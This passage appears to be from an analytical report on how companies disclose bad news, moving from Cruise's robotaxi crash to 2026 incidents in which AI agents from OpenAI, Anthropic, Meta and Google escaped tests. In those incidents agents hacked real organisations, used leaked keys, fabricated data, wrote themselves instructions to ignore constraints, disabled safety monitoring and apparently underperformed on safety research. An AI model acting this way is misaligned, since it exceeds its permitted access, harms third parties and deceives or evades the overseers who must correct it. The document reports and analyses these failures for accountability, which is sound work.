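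The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, says it did not see the full video on 3 October. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned of the second movement from another government agency. Most of the Cruise staff at the meeting remembered playing the full version, though one agreed with the DMV. An examination of the engineer's computer did not settle the question. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but that the officials may not have been able to see the end.

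Both sides agree that Cruise did not mention the dragging. Luu's detailed published notes on the report reproduce a message that the same company lawyer sent after the meeting. The lawyer wrote that her "bigger concern" was that no regulator had "really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian".

That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials. They noticed the car move a second time, asked to see it again and questioned Cruise about it. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the footage, and one compared the moment the car moved again to a "jolt of lightning". But two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024). Both accounts are plausible because the dragging appeared in only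 one of nine small pictures on the screen, and Cruise would have removed the doubt by mentioning it aloud.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Cruise said its staff had expected the video to "speak for itself" and had been preoccupied with showing that a human driver had caused the accident. Quinn Emanuel largely accepted this explanation and found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, which makes the case mainly a failure of competence rather than integrity. Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions.

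The best argument for this finding is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials the same day. A company trying to hide the dragging from one agency would be unlikely to share the video with others who might pass it on.

But an intention to play the video explains only the silence at the start of each meeting. By noon at least some staff knew that the regulators had not noticed the dragging, and nobody phoned to tell them. Some interviewees recalled a colleague's relief after the DMV meeting, and one quoted the colleague as saying that Cruise was "kind of lucky they didn't ask". Quinn Emanuel replied that relief afterwards doesn't prove an earlier intention to deceive. That is fair, but choosing not to correct a misunderstanding also misleads people.

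The investigation also had limits, as its lawyers interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included GM, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. The finding on intent concerned Cruise's dealings with regulators. The firm was harsher about Cruise's dealings with the press, concluding that Cruise had let the media believe that only the Nissan's part in the accident mattered, which was "untrue and inappropriate".

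The federal criminal case went further than Quinn Emanuel had. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The written report, dated 3 October 2023, had left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years, provided Cruise kept to the agreement. Like BP's guilty plea, this admission is weak evidence of what any particular employee intended.

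### What the omission added to the injury

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing |
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise tells NHTSA that it is pausing driverless operations everywhere |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change the software; its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigns |
| December 2023 | Much of the senior leadership leaves, and Cruise cuts 24% of its staff |
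| 2024 | Cruise settles with the injured woman, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million |
| June 2024 | The utilities commission approves a $112,500 penalty, up from Cruise's offer of $75,000 |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to the $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 2024 | GM announces that it will stop funding robotaxis |

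Some of these consequences have a clear cause. The recall and the woman's settlement followed from the accident. The three penalties, totaling about $2.1 million, were for what Cruise had told the authorities or withheld from them. That total was small compared with the settlement, and even smaller compared with the loss of the permits.

The DMV gave two reasons for suspending the permits: the car's behaviour showed that Cruise's vehicles were not safe for public use, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the second movement. In its order, the DMV didn't say whether either reason alone would have been enough.

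The timing suggests that the omission influenced the suspension. The DMV had the full video by 13 October but let the cars keep carrying passengers until it suspended Cruise on 24 October. At a meeting on 16 October, its officials accused Cruise of misleading them. The day before the suspension, a consultant told Cruise that the department was furious because it believed it had not seen the whole video. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". But eleven days is not long for an agency to study a complicated accident, and the DMV might have suspended Cruise for dragging someone down the street even if the company had been candid.

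The clearest sign that Cruise had lost credibility is that officials did not accept its word about the video. Cruise insisted that it had played the full video on 3 October, and Quinn Emanuel later judged that it probably had, or had at least tried. The DMV rejected Cruise's account. On the day of the suspension, according to Luu, Cruise's chief legal officer warned a colleague that "the word of Cruise employees won't be trusted". An injury caused by faulty software would have given officials reason to doubt the cars, but not Cruise's account of a meeting.

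Cruise made this worse by responding to the suspension the same morning with a statement that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video. The utilities commission had received the video only on 19 October, after formally requesting it. It cited the statement as misleading when it opened its own case in December.

The cause of GM's withdrawal is much harder to establish. Fortune (2024) describes how GM, which had largely let Cruise run itself, replaced nearly all of Cruise's management after the collision. When GM gave up on robotaxis more than a year later, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The suspension had given competitors time to get ahead, but GM had already spent billions of dollars on Cruise and might have stopped anyway.

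### Waymo

When the DMV suspended Cruise, it did not suspend Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. By July 2026 Waymo was operating driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that these cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only the kinds of crashes people usually report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo had earlier published its own comparison, which covered more than 22 million miles and showed 48% fewer police-reported incidents (*Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*).

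NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, also opened investigations into Waymo, one in May 2024 over collisions with objects such as gates and chains, and another in October 2025 over cars that had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software over both problems and kept its service running.

Cruise had published safety statistics, as Waymo had, so regulators did not necessarily reward Waymo for its openness. Waymo had also publicised the faults of human drivers in 2023, with a study of how often they break speed limits. The two companies' marketing therefore differed less than their later fortunes suggest. A company can also publish its average crash rates and still not tell a regulator the worst fact about a recent accident.

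Waymo may have had safer cars than Cruise. A company with a good record has more reason to publish it, as the theory of unravelling predicts, so regulators could have been responding to the record rather than its publication. The institute also criticised the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles, which relies on companies' own crash reports. A fair comparison would need a case in which a Waymo car injured someone as badly as Cruise's did and Waymo gave regulators a full account the next morning.

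## OpenAI in 2026: agent incidents it announced and incidents others revealed

Before July 2026, OpenAI's public assurances about its testing were closer to BP's green slogan than to Cruise's figures. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote of its evaluations, the tests that measure what an AI model can do, "We run these evaluations throughout model training and deployment processes". It added that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize".

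The attack on Hugging Face that July did not contradict the first statement. It took place during an evaluation, so OpenAI was doing what it had said it would do. The second statement was easier to check, because OpenAI added that it would begin reducing risks as their effects started to surface. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what the signs meant.

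The California Attorney General says in the state's lawsuit that OpenAI made firmer promises, claiming to monitor its models robustly and to test them in secure sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting the outside world. This is the state's paraphrase, and a plaintiff has an interest in making a broken promise sound firm. In its own two sentences, OpenAI says that tests take place and that early action is best, but it doesn't say that anyone watches every test.

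OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, which lists loss of control among the risks the company assesses and has sections on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. OpenAI later established that one of its agents had reached the internet without permission two days before the framework's date.

### Who knew about the attack, and when

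Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's report of 26 August, and those about a German website called DseWiki come from press reports. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, published their own investigation the same day. They examined why the models had misbehaved, so the account of what OpenAI's managers knew relies mainly on the company's own statements.

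| Date in 2026 | What happened or who found out | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Agents fill DseWiki with posts | |
| 26 May | An agent gets unintended internet access | |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff open an incident after an outage; their leaders are unaware of the messages | |
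| 10 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces an attack |
| 19 to 20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity and then to the attack | |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announces its part in the attack |
| August or earlier | OpenAI's leaders learn of the wiki posts | |
| 26 August | | OpenAI publishes its full report |
| 4 September | | Reuters and outside researchers reveal the wiki posts |
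| 5 September | | OpenAI confirms them |
| 16 September | | OpenAI publishes reporting rules and six more cases |

The agents gained control of Hugging Face servers and obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data. They also got administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack to Hugging Face and the public about a day after tracing the attack to them. The attack was already public but OpenAI's role was not, so this was partly a case of self-disclosure. However, confessing was easier than staying silent, because Hugging Face had good reason to keep looking for its attacker.

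In August OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had seen signs about six weeks before the break-in. It conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to a faster response. People might give OpenAI some credit for these admissions, but less than if it had reported the signs in May, because an investigator could have found the same records later.

California's complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it, whereas OpenAI's report says its own security alert revealed this on 19 July. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's assurances, since a company that finds its own escaped agents has at least some working oversight. But even by OpenAI's account, the alert came more than a week after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

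OpenAI had been monitoring many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations from which the attack came. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This suggests that the monitoring works, but the gap in its use makes the assurance less credible. A reader who trusted the word "throughout" would not have guessed that OpenAI tested some of its most capable hacking agents without the monitors it used elsewhere.

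In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin (2026) that the company's incidents happened because its models had improved faster than it expected and its security controls had been insufficient. The first reason resembles the excuse that preserved the credibility of Pozzi and Mazzarella's mistaken witness, but Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents.

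### A German wiki and a software repository

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DseWiki, a German site for software developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* puts the number closer to 18,000. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) notes that people had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade.

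Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks and kept them quiet while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

If "weeks" means at least two, the leaders already knew about the wiki when OpenAI published its long report on 26 August. In that case, the report was a partial confession. Dye's model suggests this was risky, because the report's thoroughness made it harder for readers to believe that OpenAI didn't know about similar incidents.

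The wiki episode separates the effect of withholding information from the effect of harm better than most of the historical cases. OpenAI quickly announced its role in the attack on Hugging Face, which did serious damage, but kept quiet about the posts on DseWiki, which did little damage to a site that hardly anyone used. Any credibility it lost over the wiki was therefore unlikely to be a response to the harm alone. However, the wiki story came out only six weeks after OpenAI's July announcement, so readers may have been reacting partly to a second escape by the same company's agents.

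OpenAI's agents also intruded on RubyGems, a public repository of code written in the Ruby language. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* lists this among the incidents that OpenAI acknowledged only after third parties had reported them. This is weaker evidence of concealment than the wiki case, because OpenAI may have learned of the intrusion from those reports, which would mean it was not watching its agents closely enough. Outsiders need to know when OpenAI found out to tell whether it failed to disclose the intrusion or failed to detect it.

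### Had OpenAI already reported the same thing?

OpenAI gave two explanations for its silence about the wiki. It said the episode was not a security incident and resembled misalignment it had already reported, where misalignment means an AI system acting against its developer's instructions or intentions. It also said that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting such episodes.

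OpenAI's earlier publications lend some support to the first explanation. In July the company described an internal model that left its test environment. thezvi explains in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that the model submitted its work to a public software project, and that later record-breaking entries in a programming contest used it. The 26 August report went further. It described agents exchanging unauthorised messages, which often began when an agent left a note in an external system, so a careful reader would not have been very surprised to hear about a wiki.

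But the same reader would not have known that agents had written 17,000 posts on someone else's website. The August report called unauthorised collaboration during training "rare" and described it in general terms, partly through a hypothetical example. The owner of DseWiki could not have learned from that description that OpenAI's agents had used the site.

OpenAI seems to have accepted this distinction. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard for revealing AI alignment* quotes a 5 September post on X in which the company wrote that it was past time to define standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". With the wiki, OpenAI had published its general assessment but withheld a fact, whereas the British government published the facts during the mad cow crisis but withheld its changed opinion of the danger.

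The claim about standards is partly true. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. The code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But these reports go to regulators rather than the public, and a dormant website full of agents' messages does not clearly fit any of these categories. OpenAI's May 2026 framework covered external reporting of "critical" incidents, but the wiki posts may not have qualified as critical.

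Because there was no reporting standard, OpenAI probably broke no rule, but that doesn't explain why it said nothing. It had published research on misalignment for years, including work on models that scheme against their developers, without waiting for a standard. It also knew that incident reports were useful. In its answers to a questionnaire in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it said that it used such reports, including those shared by other organisations, to identify risks.

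A better defence would be that the company was busy. In August its staff were investigating a serious attack, and a strange but nearly harmless episode may have seemed less urgent. Even so, OpenAI could have added a sentence to its report saying that it had found similar activity on another website and would publish the details later.

### The reporting rules of 16 September

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* 12 days after the wiki story. It covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

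Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment. The company's safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs more investigation. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish a case can appeal to senior management.

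The rules set no minimum level of damage. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* quotes OpenAI as saying that it publishes examples because they may warn other developers of problems they will face, reveal weak safeguards or challenge assumptions about how models behave. OpenAI says it leans towards publishing when it is unsure how much a case matters, and will publish before it has fixed the problem. A company that follows this policy can't demand more checking of bad news than of good, which is the habit Sandman complained about.

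Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks with different timetables.

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, usually involving third parties | No fixed date |

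The cases that matter most to outsiders therefore have no deadline for disclosure. OpenAI has a good reason not to set one, because publishing details of an intrusion before the victim has repaired the flaw could help other attackers. It may also issue a short notice before an investigation ends. But security, legal and other obligations can delay the details, and OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on.

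According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face attack would have gone to the slowest track under OpenAI's new rules. In July OpenAI announced its role in the attack within about a day, sooner than those rules would have required.

It is less clear whether the rules would have led OpenAI to disclose the wiki posts. If OpenAI's leaders had learned of them on 14 August and treated them as a minor investigation, the 12 business days would have ended on 1 September, and OpenAI would have broken the news itself. If the leaders had learned of them a week later, the deadline would have fallen on 9 September, after the Reuters story. If they had chosen the slowest track because the site belonged to a third party, they would have had no deadline.

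The rules are also voluntary, as Forlini notes, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose an incident. The Indian Express reports that the company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

### The first six reports

OpenAI published six cases with the rules. All six concerned unreleased models or training runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*.

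In two of the cases, models wrote themselves instructions that OpenAI had not authorised. In 27 of the summaries it kept of its own work, an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions to disregard its constraints. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Another model used a leaked access key without permission while looking for earnings figures for a Californian county, and made up the figures when it still couldn't find them.

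In one of the other three cases, models put files on public websites without asking the user, so that they could cite the files as sources. In another, agents in separate training runs passed one another questions and answers. In the third, a group of agents told to use only local files uploaded a shared workbook to public sites.

None of these cases was as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, but most of the reports were slow to appear. According to Financial Express, OpenAI discovered five of the cases on three dates, with one on 9 August, one on 9 July and three on 25 May. The reports were published on 16 September, which was 38, 69 and 114 days later respectively. OpenAI had not yet set a deadline, so it did not miss one, but each interval was far longer than its new target of 12 business days.

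OpenAI could also be slow to discover incidents. In October 2025, one model uploaded a file in order to cite it, and OpenAI apparently noticed only in late May 2026. A deadline that starts when the company discovers a case does not shorten such a gap.

When OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack in July, it had known for about two months that models had uploaded files to public websites without permission, but did not say so. These incidents were minor, and the staff who found them may not have connected them with a break-in, but they were evidence that agents had reached outside sites before.

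OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual instances and do not show how often its models misbehave. It also said the set was initial rather than comprehensive. Both warnings are useful because readers who saw six reports in six months might otherwise have concluded that such incidents happen about once a month.

The full number of incidents may be much larger. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of the six reports described one of those losses of control, they would cover less than 7.5% of the total. The two counts may not be comparable, because one report can cover many instances and few people would call an invented earnings figure a loss of control. To judge how selective OpenAI is, outsiders would need to know how many cases its employees flagged and how many of those it decided not to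 publish.

### Reports since September

Only one later report can be checked closely against the deadlines. On 20 October OpenAI published two cases in which agents had weakened its internal monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates them to 3 and 6 October, which is 12 and 10 weekdays before publication. OpenAI therefore met the 12-day target for cases needing a minor investigation, though it published the first on the last day allowed. If the cases had been ready to disclose, it would have missed the 6-day target.

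The longer target was probably the right one. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not yet have "a satisfying explanation" for the agents' behaviour and listed no outside victims. But a company that assigns its own cases to tracks can usually choose one whose deadline it has met. OpenAI could remove this doubt by recording the track on the day an employee flags a case and publishing that date with the report.

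By early November OpenAI had published another report, on GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a blog post by thezvi, describes an evaluation in which Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements when OpenAI presented a coding task as safety research, and about 16% when it presented a matched task as work on improving AI capabilities. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically. The blog post does not give the date when staff first noticed the problem, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI met a deadline.

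These reports are better evidence of candour than the first six because they concern models OpenAI was already selling and incidents inside the company that outsiders were unlikely to discover. Research by Krylova and colleagues found that people consider a confession most credible in those circumstances. Engadget notes that OpenAI has also reported cases in which its agents interfered with US government websites. But the company had a reason to publish besides honesty, since former employees and journalists had become much more interested in its internal affairs.

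OpenAI's newer assurances are more specific than its old ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the Hugging Face attack showed why the company should not rely on sandboxes alone. Of the most advanced models, the company writes, "We now monitor frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings." "Most" allows for exceptions, unlike the earlier "throughout". The company says the coverage includes every internal deployment in which models use tools.

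OpenAI also says that it trains these models behind barriers that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". A single escape could disprove this claim, so OpenAI, like the confident advisers in the experiments, has more credibility to gain or lose from it than from its earlier assurances.

### What outsiders can examine

In its September rules, OpenAI wrote that decisions about AI development should draw on "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". This is OpenAI's clearest statement of principle on outside scrutiny, but it doesn't specify which records outsiders may examine, who may ask for them or whether the company can refuse.

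Outsiders can't check a published report without the underlying records. Someone who has only OpenAI's summary of the 27 altered notes must trust that the company searched for others and chose fair examples. METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's answers to the OECD questionnaire, METR also tested how well o1, an earlier model, could work on its own, and Apollo, another research group, tested it for scheming. OpenAI said it reported such findings "where possible and relevant", which lets the company choose which ones to report.

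OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models. The guidelines include a section on investigating misalignment incidents. Independent reviewers might find incidents that OpenAI had missed or left out if they could compare such documents with the company's logs, but with access to only the documents, they would again have to rely on what OpenAI chose to include.

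The researchers who uncovered the wiki posts did not need OpenAI's permission, because the agents had left their messages on a website with an edit history. To learn of incidents that stay on OpenAI's own computers, outsiders depend on an employee flagging the case and managers agreeing to publish it.

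## Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026: similar test failures and a withdrawn pledge

Anthropic, Meta and Google all used Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how well AI models can hack. The models were supposed to attack invented companies in a closed environment. But a mistake in the set-up left some tests connected to the internet, and models from all three developers broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic announced its cases itself. Meta confirmed its case after a report in The Information, a technology news site, and Google confirmed its own after a report in The Wall Street Journal.

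In The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), a spokesperson for Irregular says that Google's incident involved the same issue as the other labs' and that all the relevant labs heard about it in late July. The three companies therefore had similar bad news at about the same time and released it in different ways, which allows a comparison that the BP and Cruise cases do not. The comparison is rough because the harm differed and each company chose whether to speak.

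| | Anthropic, three organisations | Anthropic, fourth case | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | April at the earliest | January | No date in its statement | May |
| Company found out | 24 July | August | Late July or earlier, going by Irregular | Late July or earlier, going by Irregular |
| Notice to those affected | 27 July, with one organisation still not reached on 30 July | By 9 September | No date in its statement | Given, but undated |
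| Publication | 30 July | 9 September | 5 August | 18 September |
| Who published first | Anthropic | Anthropic | The Information | The Wall Street Journal |
| What the announcement left out | Victims' names, most transcripts, deleted records | Victims' names, most details | Victim's name, dates, damage | Names of the victims and the model |

### Anthropic corrects its own account

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found all three incidents, and it published them six days later. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a spokesperson declined to name the victims.

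Anthropic might have been able to keep these cases quiet, which should have made its confession more credible. But silence would have been risky because Anthropic had to warn the victims and Irregular, and any of them could have talked to a reporter.

Two of the three cases involved versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that Anthropic had already named publicly. Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data, and continued after identifying the company as real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and then entered a security company's systems. In the third case, an unreleased research model broke into another company's application.

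In July Anthropic called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the models' behaviour. Its prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and their written reasoning suggested that they treated this as true. Anthropic added that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. The company drew "cautious optimism" from the cases but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

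Anthropic changed its explanation within five weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models. On 9 September it published a full assessment, for which its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the original tests while changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 acted much the same when it was given clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

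| | Anthropic on 30 July | Anthropic on 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Three | Four |
| Main cause | The test set-up | The set-up, plus biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| The newest model's decision to stop | A hopeful sign | Possibly luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns |
| The Opus 4.7 case | Access to several hundred rows of data | Also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

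Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It blamed its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. That only partly explains the error, because Anthropic could have announced the break-ins just as quickly and said that it did not yet know why the models had carried on. Most of the facts it published in July held up, but it had to take back its reassuring interpretation of them.

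When a company corrects its account in a way that makes it look worse, people have some reason to believits next one. But Anthropic also knew that others would examine the evidence. It found the fourth case while assembling material for METR, the outside group that had also investigated OpenAI's incident. The case was in test records that Anthropic's July search had missed, and METR might well have noticed the same gap.

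Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan picked out, and the company found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. Outsiders might hesitate to rely on Claude to review itself. Separately, Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The large search found that case again, so the two methods evidently don't share every weakness.

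On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident that Anthropic had not already published. It said that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Meta's short statement

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's statement to Wednesday 5 August. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, dates The Information's report to the Thursday, after the statement. That date is probably a mistake, because Osmonbekov also writes that The Information had the story first.

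Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said that its model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems much as other developers' models had. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes the statement from a news report. More worryingly, The Information cited an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the victim's internal systems.

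Meta also said that the incident had not involved an escape from a sandbox or a sophisticated cyberattack. Both denials may be accurate, since the test was already connected to the internet and an attack doesn't have to be sophisticated to succeed. But someone who read only Meta's words would not have learned what its model did to the other company. Meta told Osmonbekov that it was still investigating and would publish "a full retrospective once we have all the facts", which at least made clear that the August statement was incomplete.

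### Google's reasons for saying nothing

Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal published the story on 18 September, seven or eight weeks after Irregular says it told the labs. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, then said that Google's AI model, Gemini, had entered three websites it had mistaken for part of the test, and had stopped each time after identifying them as real companies' sites. She added that Google had made sure the three companies knew. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, a Google spokesperson said the company had also notified authorities. Google had therefore informed those who most urgently needed to know while keeping the incidents from the public.

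Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not regard the incidents as misalignment, because the model had stopped as soon as it understood what it was doing. Google also thought the incidents did not warrant public disclosure, because they had not harmed the victims.

Nine days before Google gave these reasons, Anthropic published evidence against relying on the first one. Its research model had also stopped, but it kept attacking in most reruns. Google's models may have behaved better than Anthropic's, but outsiders would need the test records or similar reruns to know.

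The argument about harm is reasonable if disclosure is meant to protect victims, since Google had already warned them. But disclosure can also show whether a failure is common. By August the public knew of such incidents at three leading developers, and a customer or lawmaker wondering how widespread the problem was would have wanted to know about a fourth. Under reporting rules like OpenAI's, the absence of harm would not have justified Google's silence.

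### Did speaking first bring gentler treatment?

The press gave Anthropic little visible credit. Fortune (2026) opened its report with the news that the company's models had hacked three organisations, days after OpenAI's disclosure. Some analysts suspected a publicity stunt. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, one of the firm's analysts jokingly paraphrases the company as boasting, "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." The article's full headline asks whether this was a "real worry or marketing".

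This suspicion complicates the advice to disclose bad news first. A developer that reports a successful break-in also advertises how capable its model is, so readers can't be sure that the disclosure hurt the developer.

By September the tone of coverage was weary, and Muncaster (2026) reported the fourth case under the headline *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. But Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* ended by noting that OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki until Reuters made it public. That contrast would probably have made readers think better of Anthropic.

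Google's silence drew some criticism. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026) ends with the words "for months", which is accurate if Google knew before Irregular's notice in late July and a slight exaggeration otherwise. But TechSpot had also criticized Anthropic, which spoke first, describing its account of 31 August as "classic corpo-speak". Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, partly excused Google by saying that the details pointed to human error. Huo (2026), in NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, criticized Meta's statement as "very brief and vague".

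Security experts mostly discussed how badly the developers had contained their models, and hardly mentioned who had confessed. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck argues that a model's own judgement can't replace technical limits on what it can reach. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised by how long Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken to notice. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, said that trust in the most advanced models "has been eroded" and expected the developers to lose business. Moussouris and Moorhead were speaking about the developers together, which suggests that one company's failures affect the reputation of the others. If customers judge the whole industry by each new case, competitors share the damage when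 a company confesses, and that company shares the damage from their bad news.

Anthropic's openness did not satisfy Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives. He sent the company questions on 10 August and called its answers "insufficient" in a second letter (Casar, 2026). Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for or told him how often its models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year. He pointed out that the company had begun its search only after OpenAI's announcement, and that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. He also cited OpenAI's technical report of 26 August as the standard for Anthropic to match.

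His list of questions not fully answered included whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents. The company announced a fourth a week after his second letter. Anthropic's summary gives only the month, August, for its discovery of the missed records, so it doesn't show whether the company already knew about the fourth incident when it replied to Casar on the 24th.

This evidence doesn't show that confessing made matters worse. A handful of articles and one congressman's letters are evidence of tone and scrutiny, but not of whether people believed the companies. Several other differences between the companies could also explain how people treated them.

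The most obvious difference is severity. One of Anthropic's models kept attacking a company it had recognised as real, while Google says its model stopped every time. But this comparison tends to favour companies that disclose less. People know about the deleted records because Anthropic disclosed them, and if Google's or Meta's cases had equally ugly details, their short statements would not have revealed them.

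Timing also matters. Anthropic spoke nine days after OpenAI, when such break-ins were still startling. By the time Google's story appeared, readers had heard several like it, and Willison (2026) joked that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench", as if hacking companies were a benchmark for comparing models.

OpenAI's earlier case may have softened the reaction to all three companies. OpenAI's models had found their own way out of a closed environment, which is more alarming than using an open connection, and both SC Media and Reuters explained the later cases by comparing them with OpenAI's. Anthropic's July statement also listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. The statement might have had a much worse reception if it had come out first.

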